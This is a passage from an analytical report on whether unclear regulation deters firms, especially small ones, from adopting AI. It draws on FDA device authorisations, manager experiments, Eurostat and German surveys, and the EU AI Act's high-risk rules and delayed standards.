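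For software that is clearly a device, the FDA has tried to reduce the kind of doubt Stern studied. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on what an application for an AI-enabled device should contain, from descriptions of the training data to plans for monitoring the device in use. It has also developed "predetermined change control plans", in which a company describes future changes to its model and gets them approved in advance. Such a plan could have suited Upstart, which gave up its no-action letter to change its lending model without waiting for a regulator. It is not yet known whether these plans have affected which companies seek authorisation.

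### Which companies hold authorisations for AI devices

Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, analysed all 1,430 entries in the FDA's public list of authorised AI-enabled devices up to the end of 2025, including 331 from that year. The devices came from 576 manufacturers, an average of about two and a half authorisations each, so the market is open to more than a few companies. Five technology companies that had moved into medicine from other fields held only 13 of the authorisations. However, a few manufacturers may still hold a large share of the total, and authorisations do not show how many hospitals use a device.

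About 96 percent of the devices reached the market through the route for products equivalent to existing ones. No more than 54 took a route for high-risk or new kinds of device. Most AI companies have therefore avoided being formally first by presenting their product as equivalent to one the FDA had already accepted. This is easiest in radiology, which has many earlier devices to cite and accounted for more than three-quarters of authorisations between 2023 and 2025.

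Start-ups were more willing than large established manufacturers to work outside radiology. The odds that a start-up's device was in another specialty were about five times as high. If a tenth of the large manufacturers' devices were outside radiology, the share for start-ups would be about 36 percent. This is compatible with Stern's finding that small firms seldom go first. Many large manufacturers sell scanners and add AI to them, which keeps them in radiology whatever the rules are. The other specialties also include long-established ones such as cardiology, where a newcomer may find plenty of precedents.

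Lee and Youn individually checked only the manufacturers with the most devices and classified the rest by founding year and naming conventions, so some companies are probably in the wrong group. They also report that the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.738 to 0.612. Here the index measures how concentrated authorisations are across medical specialties, so its fall does not show that large companies lost ground to small ones.

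### Suppliers that stay outside FDA review

Software that is not a device does not appear on the FDA's list, and its suppliers don't have to register it anywhere else with the agency. There seems to be no study comparing how carefully suppliers of device and non-device software test their products.

The four conditions for exemption favour software that shows its reasoning, so an exempt product may be more transparent than one that needs authorisation. But suppliers judge for themselves whether they meet the conditions, and two suppliers with the same software could decide differently. When the answer is unclear, a careful supplier may apply for authorisation to be safe, or drop the feature that caused the doubt, while a less careful one declares its product exempt and starts selling.

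Interviews give some support to the idea that careful companies hold back. In *Stuck in translation* (2023), a study of obstacles to responsible digital health, people who worked with drug and device companies described a "caution first" culture that came from years of strict approval processes. They said the lack of clear rules for digital products discouraged these companies from developing them, even where patients would probably have benefited. Employees may overstate how much of their company's hesitation is due to the law. But the cautious companies in these interviews were large incumbents, like the banks that left FHA lending, whereas the usual argument is that small firms hold back.

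*Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745*, a review of research on medical software in Europe, found that a lack of regulatory knowledge can keep companies, especially start-ups, out of the market, and that acquiring the expertise adds to their costs. The AI Act adds separate duties for AI in medical products. A large company may therefore stay out because it has a reputation to protect, and a start-up because it can't afford to find out what the rules require. Neither study followed the suppliers that went ahead, so it is unknown whether they were less careful.

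## Surveys and an experiment: does unclear law keep firms from using AI?

Most organisations that could use AI are shops, factories and offices that, unlike banks and device makers, have no specialised regulator. No official register records why they adopted AI or decided against it, so researchers have to ask them. The most informative sources are a 2019 experiment with American managers and a regular survey of businesses by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. In both, legal worries discourage some firms, but only the experiment suggests that small firms are the most easily discouraged.

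### An experiment with American managers

Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?*, tested how information about regulation affects managers' plans. They recruited managers through an online survey company and kept 1,245 who worked at businesses with at least 50 employees in health care, transport, or retail and wholesale. Everyone read a short text about the spread of AI. For a control group, it ended with a paragraph that mentioned safety, bias and privacy but no laws. The other managers, chosen at random, read instead about one of four kinds of regulation:

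- the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill in Congress that would have made firms disclose how they used AI and how it affected safety, fairness and privacy
- the plans of their own industry's federal agency, which was the FDA for health care, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration for transport, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for retail
- existing law, such as liability for negligence and the rules against discrimination at work
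- California's new privacy law, which was due to take effect in 2020

The managers then gave the number of business processes, from zero to ten or more, in which they would adopt AI the following year. The average answer was 3.4. Reading about the bill lowered it by 0.55, or about 16 percent. Reading the reminder of existing law lowered it by 0.62, and reading about the privacy law lowered it by 0.44. Reading about the agencies' plans had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance.

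Lee and colleagues also compared firms with annual revenue above and below $10 million. The table shows the approximate change in the number of processes.

| What managers read about | All firms | Revenue under $10 million | Revenue of $10 million or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed AI law | −16% | −21% | −12% |
| Their industry's agency | −10% | −17% | −3% |
| Existing law | −17% | −24% | −11% |
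| California's privacy law | −12% | −24% | −2% |

All four texts significantly reduced planned adoption at the smaller firms, and none did at the larger ones. This is some of the most direct support for the claim that legal risk deters small firms more. However, Lee and colleagues do not report testing the difference between the two groups, and the margins of error suggest that only the difference for the privacy law comes close to statistical significance.

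Managers of larger firms reacted differently. After the reminder of existing law, they planned to hire more managers and spend a larger share of their AI budget on strategy. After reading about the bill, they moved about 5 percent of the budget into hiring people to run AI systems, while managers of smaller firms moved about 6 percent into strategy, mostly from staff training. Large firms seem to respond to a new rule by adding staff, while small firms have to cut other spending.

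The division by size is rough. Every firm in the sample was supposed to have at least 50 employees, yet 22 percent of the managers reported revenue below $1 million, which would be less than $20,000 per employee. Some may have given the revenue of a single branch. About three-quarters said that their business already used machine learning, so the results are mostly about firms expanding their use of AI. They are less informative about firms deciding whether to start, and they don't cover businesses with fewer than 50 employees.

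### Whether the managers reacted to unclear rules

The experiment varied whether managers read about rules, and which ones, but not how clear the rules were. Lee and colleagues attribute the effect of reading about existing law to uncertainty about how it applies to AI. But those managers also read that their company could be liable for harm to the public and for decisions about hiring and firing. A manager who understood the law might still have cut back on AI for fear of being sued.

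They also suggest that clearer rules could increase adoption on balance, because the proposed AI law deterred managers no more than a reminder of the laws they already faced. This would follow if a new law replaced the old ones, but a law like the Algorithmic Accountability Act would have added to them.

The agency texts come closest to a comparison between strict and vague rules. Health care managers read that the FDA intended to approve AI products before sale and to approve later changes to the algorithms, which is strict and fairly specific. Their planned adoption fell by only about 3 percent. Retail managers read that the FTC had held hearings and would "likely" require companies to assess their AI systems, under guidelines still to come. Their planned adoption fell by 24 percent. We would expect this pattern if vague rules deterred firms more than strict ones. But retail managers cut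 their plans by a similar amount whichever text they read, so the difference may come from the industry rather than the wording.

The experiment also measured only managers' intentions, minutes after they had read about legal risks. They planned to use AI in fewer processes, but did not plan to spend significantly less on it. It is unknown what any of the firms did afterward. The managers were also considering AI in 2019, when few of their employees had tried it.

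### What European firms told Eurostat

Eurostat's survey covers about 157,000 enterprises with at least ten people, from most industries outside farming, mining and finance. In 2025, 20 percent of EU enterprises used AI. The share was 17 percent for small enterprises (10 to 49 people), 30 percent for medium-sized ones (50 to 249) and 55 percent for large ones.

Some non-users in the survey also gave their reasons for not using AI, and they could give more than one. In 2025, 70.3 percent of them cited a lack of expertise, 53.6 percent unclear legal consequences, and 52.7 percent concerns about violating data protection and privacy. Only 17.8 percent said AI would not be useful to them. The figures come from *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, an analysis by the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry.

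These percentages cover only enterprises that had considered using AI and did not use it, so they don't show that unclear law keeps half of Europe's non-users away from AI. This group made up 11.1 percent of all enterprises, and 53.6 percent of it cited legal uncertainty, which is about 6 percent of all enterprises. The AI Council points out that the survey provides no information on why firms that never considered AI don't use it.

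The share of firms citing legal uncertainty barely rose from 2024, when it was 52.5 percent among the same kind of firms. The share citing data protection rose more, by almost four percentage points. But concern about data protection is a poor measure of ambiguity, because a firm may know exactly what the GDPR requires and still doubt that it can comply.

### Small, medium-sized and large enterprises

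Markeviciute, in *Why European businesses are not using AI tools*, reports that 7.5 percent of all medium-sized enterprises and 8.1 percent of all large ones gave legal uncertainty as a reason for not using AI. The average for all enterprises is about 6 percent, so the figure for small ones must be lower. This is the opposite of what we would expect if unclear law mainly deterred small firms.

How much lower follows from the other numbers. Let s, m and l be the shares of enterprises that are small, medium-sized and large, which add up to 1, and let x be the percentage of small enterprises that cite legal uncertainty. The averages for AI use and for legal uncertainty then require

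17.0s + 30.4m + 55.0l = 19.95

x · s + 7.5m + 8.1l = 5.95

The value of x is between about 5.5 and 5.8 percent for any mix of sizes that satisfies the equation for AI use. The table uses 5.6 percent, and the last three figures for small enterprises are estimated the same way.

| | Small | Medium-sized | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI | 17% | 30% | 55% |
| Cite legal uncertainty, as a share of all enterprises | about 5.6% | 7.5% | 8.1% |
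| Cite legal uncertainty, as a share of non-users | about 7% | 11% | 18% |
| Cite missing expertise, as a share of all enterprises | about 7% | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| Number citing legal uncertainty for every 100 citing missing expertise | about 78 | 71 | 79 |

Large enterprises that do not use AI are more than twice as likely as small ones to give legal uncertainty as a reason. This doesn't mean that the law confuses large enterprises more, because only enterprises that have considered AI get the question, and large ones are probably more likely to have considered it. A fairer comparison would include only firms that had considered AI, but the published figures by size are percentages of all enterprises.

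The last row of the table avoids this problem because both reasons come from the same group of firms. Relative to a lack of expertise, legal uncertainty is about as common in small enterprises as in large ones. So among firms that have considered using AI, size seems to make little difference to how much they worry about the law.

The same figures put an upper limit on how much clearer law could change which firms use AI. If every enterprise citing legal uncertainty adopted AI as soon as the law became clear, AI use would rise from 17 to about 23 percent among small enterprises and from 55 to 63 percent among large ones. This exaggerates the effect, since many of these enterprises also have other reasons for not using AI. Small enterprises would gain more in proportion but would still be far behind. On this evidence, unclear law explains only a small part of the difference in AI use between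 small and large firms.

### Firms that never considered AI

About six in seven European enterprises without AI had never considered it. National surveys find the same pattern. Statistik Austria (2026) reports that 77 percent of Austrian non-users had not considered AI. It also reports that 11 percent cited legal uncertainty and 15 percent cited missing expertise. These two figures fit Eurostat's results only if they are percentages of all non-users, although the agency's wording suggests that they are percentages of the firms that had considered AI. If they are percentages of all non-users, about half of the Austrian non-users that had considered AI cited legal uncertainty.

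*Fast 90 Prozent der Betriebe ohne KI-Nutzung sehen keine Anwendungsmöglichkeiten* (2026), from Germany's Institute for Employment Research (IAB), reports that nearly 90 percent of workplaces that don't use AI see no application for it. Gasparro and Wiemann (2026) studied workplaces in the state of Baden-Württemberg that neither used AI nor planned to. Their main reason was also that they saw no use for it. Other reasons included legal uncertainty, missing knowledge and incompatible systems.

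This is consistent with Eurostat's finding that few firms consider AI useless, because the surveys cover different firms. Eurostat asks about reasons only if a firm has considered using AI, and firms that see no use for it seldom have. Legal uncertainty may still matter at this earlier stage. The owner of a small company who has heard that AI rules are complicated may never look for a way to use it, and would then truthfully report seeing none. The surveys here could not detect this. But it would be wrong to count all these firms as deterred by the law, since a roofing company with eleven employees may simply have little use for AI.

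### German figures for 2026

*Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), an announcement by Germany's national statistical office, Destatis, reports that 37 percent of German enterprises with at least ten employees used AI in 2026, up from 26 percent a year earlier. Destatis' *Enterprises using artificial intelligence (AI) technologies, by employment size class* (2026) puts the share at 33 percent for small enterprises, 49 percent for medium-sized ones and 73 percent for large ones.

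In 2025, about 23 percent of small German enterprises and 57 percent of large ones used AI. The share had risen in a year by more than two-fifths among small enterprises and by a little over a quarter among large ones. Doubt about the law did not prevent this rapid growth, though it may have slowed it.

Knauth (2026) reports in *Befragung zu IT-Technologien* that German firms not using AI still gave unclear legal consequences as one of their reasons. But only 18 percent of these firms had considered using AI.

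The official survey leaves out the smallest businesses, but *Small and medium-sized enterprises are increasingly using artificial intelligence* (2026), by KfW Research at Germany's state-owned development bank, includes them. Between 2022 and 2024, 19 percent of businesses with fewer than five employees used AI, compared with 36 percent of SMEs with more than 50. The smallest businesses have the least money for legal advice, so if legal costs were the main obstacle, we might expect even fewer of them to use AI. They may be using ordinary tools that raise few legal questions, or using them without considering those questions.

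### Whether legal doubts still hold back adoption

A firm's stated reason is not always its real one. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, therefore tested whether AI use was actually lower where more firms reported a given obstacle. They combined Eurostat's results for 24 industries in 15 EU countries in 2021, 2023, 2024 and 2025, which gave them 1,400 observations. In simplified form, they estimated

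A = β · O + γ · X + country effect + industry effect + year effect

A is AI use in one industry of one country in one year, O is the share of firms there reporting an obstacle, and X covers conditions that existed before the period, such as spending on IT training. The country and industry effects remove differences unrelated to the obstacle. For example, Danish firms may use a lot of AI in general, and construction firms little. The model then tests whether, when unusually many Danish construction firms report the obstacle, they use less AI than expected from these two tendencies.

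Cette and colleagues sorted the obstacles into three groups: legal uncertainty combined with ethical and privacy concerns; cost; and what they call mismatches, such as missing expertise, poor data, incompatible systems and a lack of useful applications. The table shows how much the share of firms using at least three AI technologies changes when an obstacle becomes more common, with both measured in standard deviations.

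| Obstacle | Average of 2021–2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal, ethical and privacy concerns | −0.16 | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Cost | −0.11 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Mismatches | +0.03 (not significant) | −0.27 |

Until 2024, industries with more legal, ethical and privacy concerns used less AI. By 2025 this link had disappeared, even though more firms reported such concerns. Cette and colleagues suggest that worries about the law held firms back while AI was new, and that firms were later limited mainly by a lack of the skills, data and systems to use it.

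That is plausible and agrees with the German growth figures, but the change is less certain than it looks in the table. Each column rests on only 350 observations, and the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates for legal, ethical and privacy concerns overlap slightly. The obstacles also tend to occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. When Cette and colleagues entered them one at a time, each was linked to lower AI use.

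Growing interest in AI could also hide a deterrent effect. When more firms in an industry consider AI, some adopt it and others report legal doubts, so adoption and reported doubts rise together. Cette and colleagues tried to rule out such problems by predicting an industry's obstacles from the answers in other countries, and their main results stayed the same. They acknowledge that this only reduces the problem.

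The study has two further limits as evidence about who uses AI. It groups legal uncertainty with privacy and ethical concerns, which can arise even when the law is clear. It also compares whole industries, so it cannot show whether small firms within an industry react more strongly than large ones. The average size of an industry's firms had no measurable effect once the model accounted for country and industry.

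By contrast, some clear but strict rules were linked to lower AI use throughout the period. In industries where workers change jobs often, firms used less AI in countries with stricter rules on hiring and firing. Such rules make it expensive to reorganise work around a new technology, so they can deter firms even when their meaning is clear.

### Why industry surveys report larger effects

Surveys by companies and trade groups tend to attribute more of firms' hesitation to regulation. Their sponsors include ACT, an app developers' association that receives funding from Apple; Amazon Web Services, which sells cloud computing and AI; and Dentons, a law firm that advises clients on AI rules. The two technology sponsors have an interest in lighter regulation, and a law firm gains clients when companies worry about compliance. The answers may still be accurate, but these interests are a reason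 to check each survey's respondents and questions.

The choice of firms to survey can greatly change the result. In Eurostat's data, firms that cite legal uncertainty as a barrier to using AI make up 6 percent of all enterprises but 54 percent of non-users that had considered AI. A pollster who contacts only companies interested in AI will get a number closer to 54. The choice of questions also matters, because someone asked only about regulation cannot say that the real problem is a lack of skilled staff, which is the most common answer when Eurostat offers both.

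Even simple counts of AI users can vary widely. *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026), by the German digital industry association Bitkom, found that 57 percent of companies used AI, 20 points more than the official figure for the same year. According to dpa-AFX's *Mehrheit der Unternehmen nutzt KI* (2026), Bitkom surveyed companies with at least 20 employees, while the official survey includes those with as few as ten. That can explain only part of the gap, because the official figure for enterprises with 50 to 249 employees is still only 49 percent. The rest presumably comes from differences in sampling or in what counts as using AI.

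Surveys of non-users also tend to exaggerate the effect of legal doubt because they leave out firms that have the same doubts and use AI anyway. KMU Forschung Austria, a research institute, surveyed Austrian information and consulting businesses in 2026. Of those active in AI, 39 percent named a lack of clarity about legal consequences as one of their main problems, and 46 percent named data protection. Since so many firms went ahead despite legal doubts, the 54 percent among those that held back seems much weaker evidence that such doubts stopped them. The two surveys differ in country, industry and year, so the difference between the percentages can't be used to estimate how many firms the law deterred. Detailed interviews, such as those with German AI companies about the AI Act, are better at showing what a firm did because of its doubts, but they reach far fewer firms.

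### How careful the firms that stay out are

None of these surveys measures how careful the non-users are. A firm may cite legal uncertainty because it has studied the rules and found them unclear, or because it has never looked at them, and Eurostat's data do not distinguish the two. Large enterprises were somewhat more likely than medium-sized ones to cite concerns about violating data protection (9.3 versus 8.0 percent), but this could reflect the amount of personal data they hold as much as how careful they are.

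Lee and colleagues asked managers how important they considered safety, privacy, bias and transparency, but only after the managers had read about regulation. All four texts made managers rate safety as more important, so the ratings partly reflect the experiment rather than how careful the managers were beforehand. They therefore can't show whether the most conscientious managers cut their plans most.

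Cette and colleagues' data include a proxy for caution, which is how much an industry had invested in management and IT skills before the period. Industries that had invested more went on to use more AI. We would expect the opposite if well-managed firms were generally the ones that held back. But the proxy is weak, because a well-managed firm can still be reckless.

More is known about the firms that adopted AI. Statistik Austria's *IKT-Einsatz in Unternehmen 2025* reports that 34 percent of Austrian enterprises using AI had internal guidelines for it, and nine in ten of those guidelines covered data protection or other legal requirements. A larger share of AI users, 83 percent, gave employees access to some kind of AI training, mostly informal. It is impossible to say whether the non-users would have been more careful, because a firm without AI has no reason to write rules for it.

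## The EU AI Act and smaller companies

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties for high-risk systems will not begin until December 2027, and most of the technical standards that should explain those duties are unfinished. Small AI companies have therefore had to decide whether to build, change or drop products years before anyone can penalise them under these rules. Because they have so far reacted only to what they expect, the Act is a useful case for studying the effects of regulatory uncertainty. But they expect the duties to be demanding as well as unclear, so here too the effects of uncertainty are mixed with those of strictness.

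### How a company classifies its own system

The provider of an AI system judges whether it is high-risk. No authority settles the question in advance, and a national market surveillance authority may later disagree with the provider. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes into the category. The first covers systems that are products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices, or safety components of such products, if the product needs an outside conformity check. The second is Annex III, a list of uses in areas such as hiring, education and credit.

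Suppose a three-person firm sells software for screening CVs. It licenses a general-purpose model from a large developer and adapts it so that employers can upload applications and get a ranked shortlist.

The firm must first establish whether its product is an AI system. The Act covers software that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations, which a language model plainly does. It is less certain whether the Act covers a program that only sorts job applications by keywords the employer has typed in.

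Annex III is clear about CV-screening software. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, it lists software that analyses and filters job applications, including by screening CVs. The European Commission's public overview page, *AI Act*, also gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use.

The exceptions in Article 6(3) are harder to apply. A system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. This is possible only if the system does at least one of the following:

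- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished
- detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepares for an assessment that falls under Annex III

A system that profiles people, which means evaluating their personal characteristics automatically, never qualifies.

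These conditions left the CV firm in doubt. It could argue that its software only prepares a shortlist and that the employer makes the decision. A regulator could answer that a person may never read the application of someone left off the shortlist, or that scoring applicants is profiling. The Commission took the stricter view in its draft guidelines in May 2026, more than 21 months after the Act entered into force. In one example, a firm uses AI to recruit apprentices, perhaps by screening CVs or generating shortlists, and the Commission concludes that none of the exceptions apply. Angene (2026) adds in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a hiring tool may be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, tools with a purely logistical role are likely to avoid the high-risk category, which would probably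 include software that only schedules interviews.

The firm now has a fairly clear but provisional answer. The guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

A provider that relies on an exception must document its reasoning before the product goes on sale and register the product in an EU database. Regulators can easily find careful firms in the database, but a firm that never asks whether its product is high-risk will not appear there.

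### Whether adapting a bought model makes the firm a provider

Article 25 determines who has a provider's duties when several companies have worked on a system. A company takes on these duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The CV firm has turned a general-purpose tool into a hiring tool and sells it under its own name, so it is clearly a provider.

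Its customers' position is less clear. An employer that uses the software is normally a deployer, which has lighter duties than a provider. If the employer retrains the software on its own past hiring decisions, it may have substantially modified it and become a provider too. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. Until it publishes them, the firm cannot tell customers with confidence how much they can change the software without becoming providers. A cautious employer might prefer a larger supplier whose lawyers are willing to give an answer.

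The firm also needs information about the model it licensed. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, requires the original provider of a repurposed system to give the new provider technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and allow targeted access for testing. These duties do not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to become a high-risk one. A large developer may therefore be able to avoid them with a sentence in its terms of use. The small firm would then have to prove that its system complies without being able to inspect the system's most important part.

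Under a separate rule, anyone who supplies a model or another component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and access the provider needs. This rule has no exemption for suppliers that rule out high-risk uses, so how much help the firm can demand may depend on whether it bought a finished system or a component. A firm that uses a model through an online service may find it hard to tell which it has bought.

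### Proving compliance without finished standards

The provider of a high-risk system must meet requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also needs a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for developing the product and monitoring it after sale. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve outside inspectors, so the CV firm assesses its own product and declares that it complies.

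*European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) describes the Act's requirements as deliberately abstract, with technical standards to supply the detail. For example, the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but does not specify what level is appropriate for a system that ranks job applicants. Without a harmonised standard to follow, a firm is not legally presumed to comply, so it has to choose its own tests and be ready to persuade a regulator that they were sufficient.

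Compliance is probably easier for a large company. The *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022) covered 113 AI start-ups and 15 venture capital firms. It notes that large companies often have quality systems from other regulated products, while many start-ups have only one or two AI systems and no established procedures. Half of the 63 start-ups that estimated their compliance costs expected to pay between €160,000 and €330,000. A French start-up with four people and no "quality referent" said it could not estimate its costs.

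### How many systems are high-risk

Estimates of how many AI systems are high-risk differ widely, which is a sign of ambiguity. The most direct evidence comes from a 2023 study by appliedAI, a Munich initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry. Of 106 AI systems used in companies, appliedAI classified 18 percent as high-risk and 42 percent as low-risk, but could not classify the other 40 percent. Employment was one of the areas that caused the most doubt.

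| Estimate | What it covers | High-risk share |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's impact assessment | AI systems in the EU | 5–15% |
| appliedAI | 106 systems used in companies | 18–58% |
| *AI Act Impact Survey* | Main products of 113 start-ups | 33–50% |
| Kilian and colleagues | AI companies in the EU | 10–20% |

Some of this variation comes from the samples. Start-ups may build more products for sensitive uses than other companies, and those in the survey classified their own products. The appliedAI range has a different cause, because the same people examined the same systems and could not narrow it further. However, the appliedAI study and the start-up survey both used drafts of the Act, so they cannot show how much doubt the final text left.

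### Missed deadlines

The authorities that were supposed to explain the Act repeatedly missed their deadlines. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the history of the standards, which two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Commission also had to publish its classification guidelines by 2 February 2026. The Commission released only a draft, in May.

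| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards by April 2025 |
| August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss an extended deadline |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus |
| 2 February 2026 | The Commission misses its deadline for classification guidelines |
| 19 May 2026 | The Commission publishes draft guidelines |
| 24 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI appears in the EU's Official Journal |
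| October 2026 | The first harmonised standard appears, on quality management |
| 2 August 2027 | New deadline for national sandboxes (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for the uses in Annex III (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

In the recitals of the amending law, the European Parliament and Council blame the postponement on late standards and guidance and the slow creation of national authorities, which made compliance more burdensome than they had expected. In its press release *AI Act* (2026), Parliament describes the aim as preventing legal uncertainty. Parliament approved the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

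For eight months, the proposal to postpone the duties added to the uncertainty, because companies preparing for August 2026 did not know whether that date would change. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the law postponing them entered into force three days after publication, less than a week before the duties would have begun.

The companies that Kilian and colleagues interviewed needed at least 12 months to put the standards into practice and expected to have about six. A company that allowed itself a year would have had to start by August 2025. The Commission had not yet proposed a postponement then, and there were no standards to follow, so a company that waited would have avoided a lot of guesswork.

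The same problem could recur in 2027. The duties for hiring software now begin on 2 December 2027, but in October 2026, just over a year earlier, only the standard on quality management was ready. The Commission's guidance on monitoring a product after sale is due in September 2027, three months before the duties begin. The final classification guidelines should arrive sooner, since the Commission planned to adopt them by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

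National sandboxes may also come too late to help much. Member states have until August 2027 to open them, four months before the first duties begin. Tests in Britain's financial sandbox lasted six months, so one that long starting in August 2027 would end after the CV firm had to comply. The Commission's AI Office may open another sandbox for the whole EU, with priority for smaller companies. But it would mainly admit systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The CV firm would not qualify because it licenses its model from someone else.

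### What small companies said they would do

The *AI Act Impact Survey* asked start-ups about their plans in late 2022, when the Act was still a draft. About half expected to develop AI more slowly. About 12 percent were considering leaving the EU or giving up AI, according to the detailed results, but the summary puts the figure at 16 percent. About 16 percent expected the Act to help their business. Almost three-quarters of the investors surveyed expected it to make European AI start-ups less competitive, and some considered moving money to low-risk products or out of Europe.

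These answers are weak evidence of what the companies went on to do. They concern a draft that legislators later changed, and saying in a survey that it might relocate doesn't commit a company to moving. The organisers, a group of start-up centres and national AI associations, also used the results to press for a lighter law. One healthcare start-up in the survey said it had already cancelled a product, software to predict hospitals' demand for donated blood, but it blamed the GDPR.

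*Uncertainty as a Primary Barrier for Trustworthy AI* (Jarvers, Ullstein and Grossklags, 2025) draws on a survey of 21 German SMEs that develop AI and 13 interviews with such companies and other people in the industry, all conducted after the Act became law. The companies found the definitions, scope and guidance unclear. They responded by delaying compliance work, modifying products to reduce the regulatory burden, and often turning to outside experts and certification. Jarvers and colleagues conclude that uncertainty was the main obstacle, although the SMEs were also short of time, money and staff. How well companies expected to cope depended on their size and their experience with compliance.

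Companies can respond in any of these ways without leaving the market. A company that delays compliance can keep selling its product because the duties have not begun, so it loses much less by waiting than it would by pausing investment, the kind of waiting Stokey describes. A company that pays for outside experts presumably intends to stay.

Modifying the product has more effect on who controls AI. If the CV firm removed its ranking feature and kept only interview scheduling, it would stay in business but no longer supply AI that influences hiring. A count of companies would not show this change. If enough small suppliers did the same, high-risk uses could be left to large suppliers even if few small ones closed.

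*European AI Standards* draws on interviews with 23 organisations, from start-ups to large companies and public bodies, including the French model developer Mistral and the German defence company Helsing. The organisations were concerned about the short time to prepare, the annual cost of complying with standards, and unequal influence over how the standards are written. All of them had decided to meet the high-risk standards, so the interviews leave out companies that had already given up on meeting them.

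*“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), a study for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, comes closest to testing the claim about careful and careless firms. It draws on 15 interviews with companies and civil society organisations and a workshop with 15 participants. The responses it identifies include avoiding AI or high-risk products, longer development times, and "calculated non-compliance", in which a company knowingly accepts the risk of breaking the rules. We would expect the first and last of these if careful companies held back while less scrupulous ones went ahead. But a study this small cannot establish how common either response is, or whether the companies avoiding high-risk products are the careful ones.

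The two interview studies are not fully independent, because Robert Kilian worked on both. He runs a company that tests AI systems and sits on the board of the German AI Association, which supported the Bertelsmann study. A testing company may gain customers from demanding rules, whereas the association's members would benefit from lighter ones, so it is not obvious which way these interests would influence his work.

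### Whether companies have actually left

Interviews and one-off surveys cannot show how many companies the Act has driven out, because they do not follow the same companies over time and tend to miss those that have closed. A better test would compare the number and funding of start-ups in high-risk and low-risk uses before and after 2024, preferably both in Europe and elsewhere. Even then, rapid growth in AI could hide a moderate effect. The evidence on funding here consists of what investors planned in 2022 and the investor scepticism that Hacker and colleagues listed among their findings in 2025.

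Research on abandoned AI projects suggests caution about blaming the law for every cancelled product. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, reviewed about 160 academic and other sources on why organisations decide against building an AI system or stop work on one. They then examined real cases from a database of AI incidents and a survey of practitioners. They sort the reasons into six groups:

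- ethical concerns
- feedback from employees, users and others
- technical problems during development
- changes within the organisation
- a lack of money, skills or computing power
- legal and regulatory concerns

Chappidi and Singh list a lack of regulatory guidance separately from the work of complying with AI regulations, which matches the difference between ambiguity and strictness. A small company that gives up a hiring product could easily have several of these reasons at once, such as too little data, no customers willing to run a trial, and a lawyer who cannot say what the Act requires. If the company tells an interviewer that it stopped because of the Act, it may be sincere and still leave out most of the explanation. The study is not specific to Europe or to small companies, so it cannot provide the missing count of exits.

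### Relief for SMEs and somewhat larger companies

The Act has limited fines for SMEs from the start. For most breaches of the high-risk duties, a large company faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For an SME, the maximum is the lower of the two, so if the CV firm has a turnover of €400,000, it can be fined at most €12,000.

The amending law extended this and other relief to small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown the SME definition but have fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine for such a breach fell from €15 million to €3 million. The lower limit does not apply to small mid-caps that engage in prohibited practices.

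| Kind of relief | Who could use it before | Who can use it now |
|---|---|---|
| Lower maximum fines | SMEs | SMEs and, for most breaches, small mid-caps |
| Simplified technical documentation | SMEs | SMEs and small mid-caps |
| Simplified quality management system | Microenterprises (fewer than ten people) | SMEs without partner or linked companies |

The extension lets growing companies keep their relief for longer, but one that outgrows the new category will still lose it.

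Most of the relief makes the rules less strict without making them clearer. The Commission still has to produce the simplified documentation form and the guidelines on simplified quality management, and the law sets no date for either. Until they appear, a small company can't know how much less it may do than a large one.

Legislators did revise the definition of a safety component, which they thought lacked "the necessary clarity". It now excludes systems that only serve purposes such as convenience or better performance, unless a failure would endanger health or safety. This could save a small manufacturer from needing a legal opinion, but it also takes some systems out of the high-risk category. The change doesn't affect the CV firm, whose product is high-risk under Annex III.

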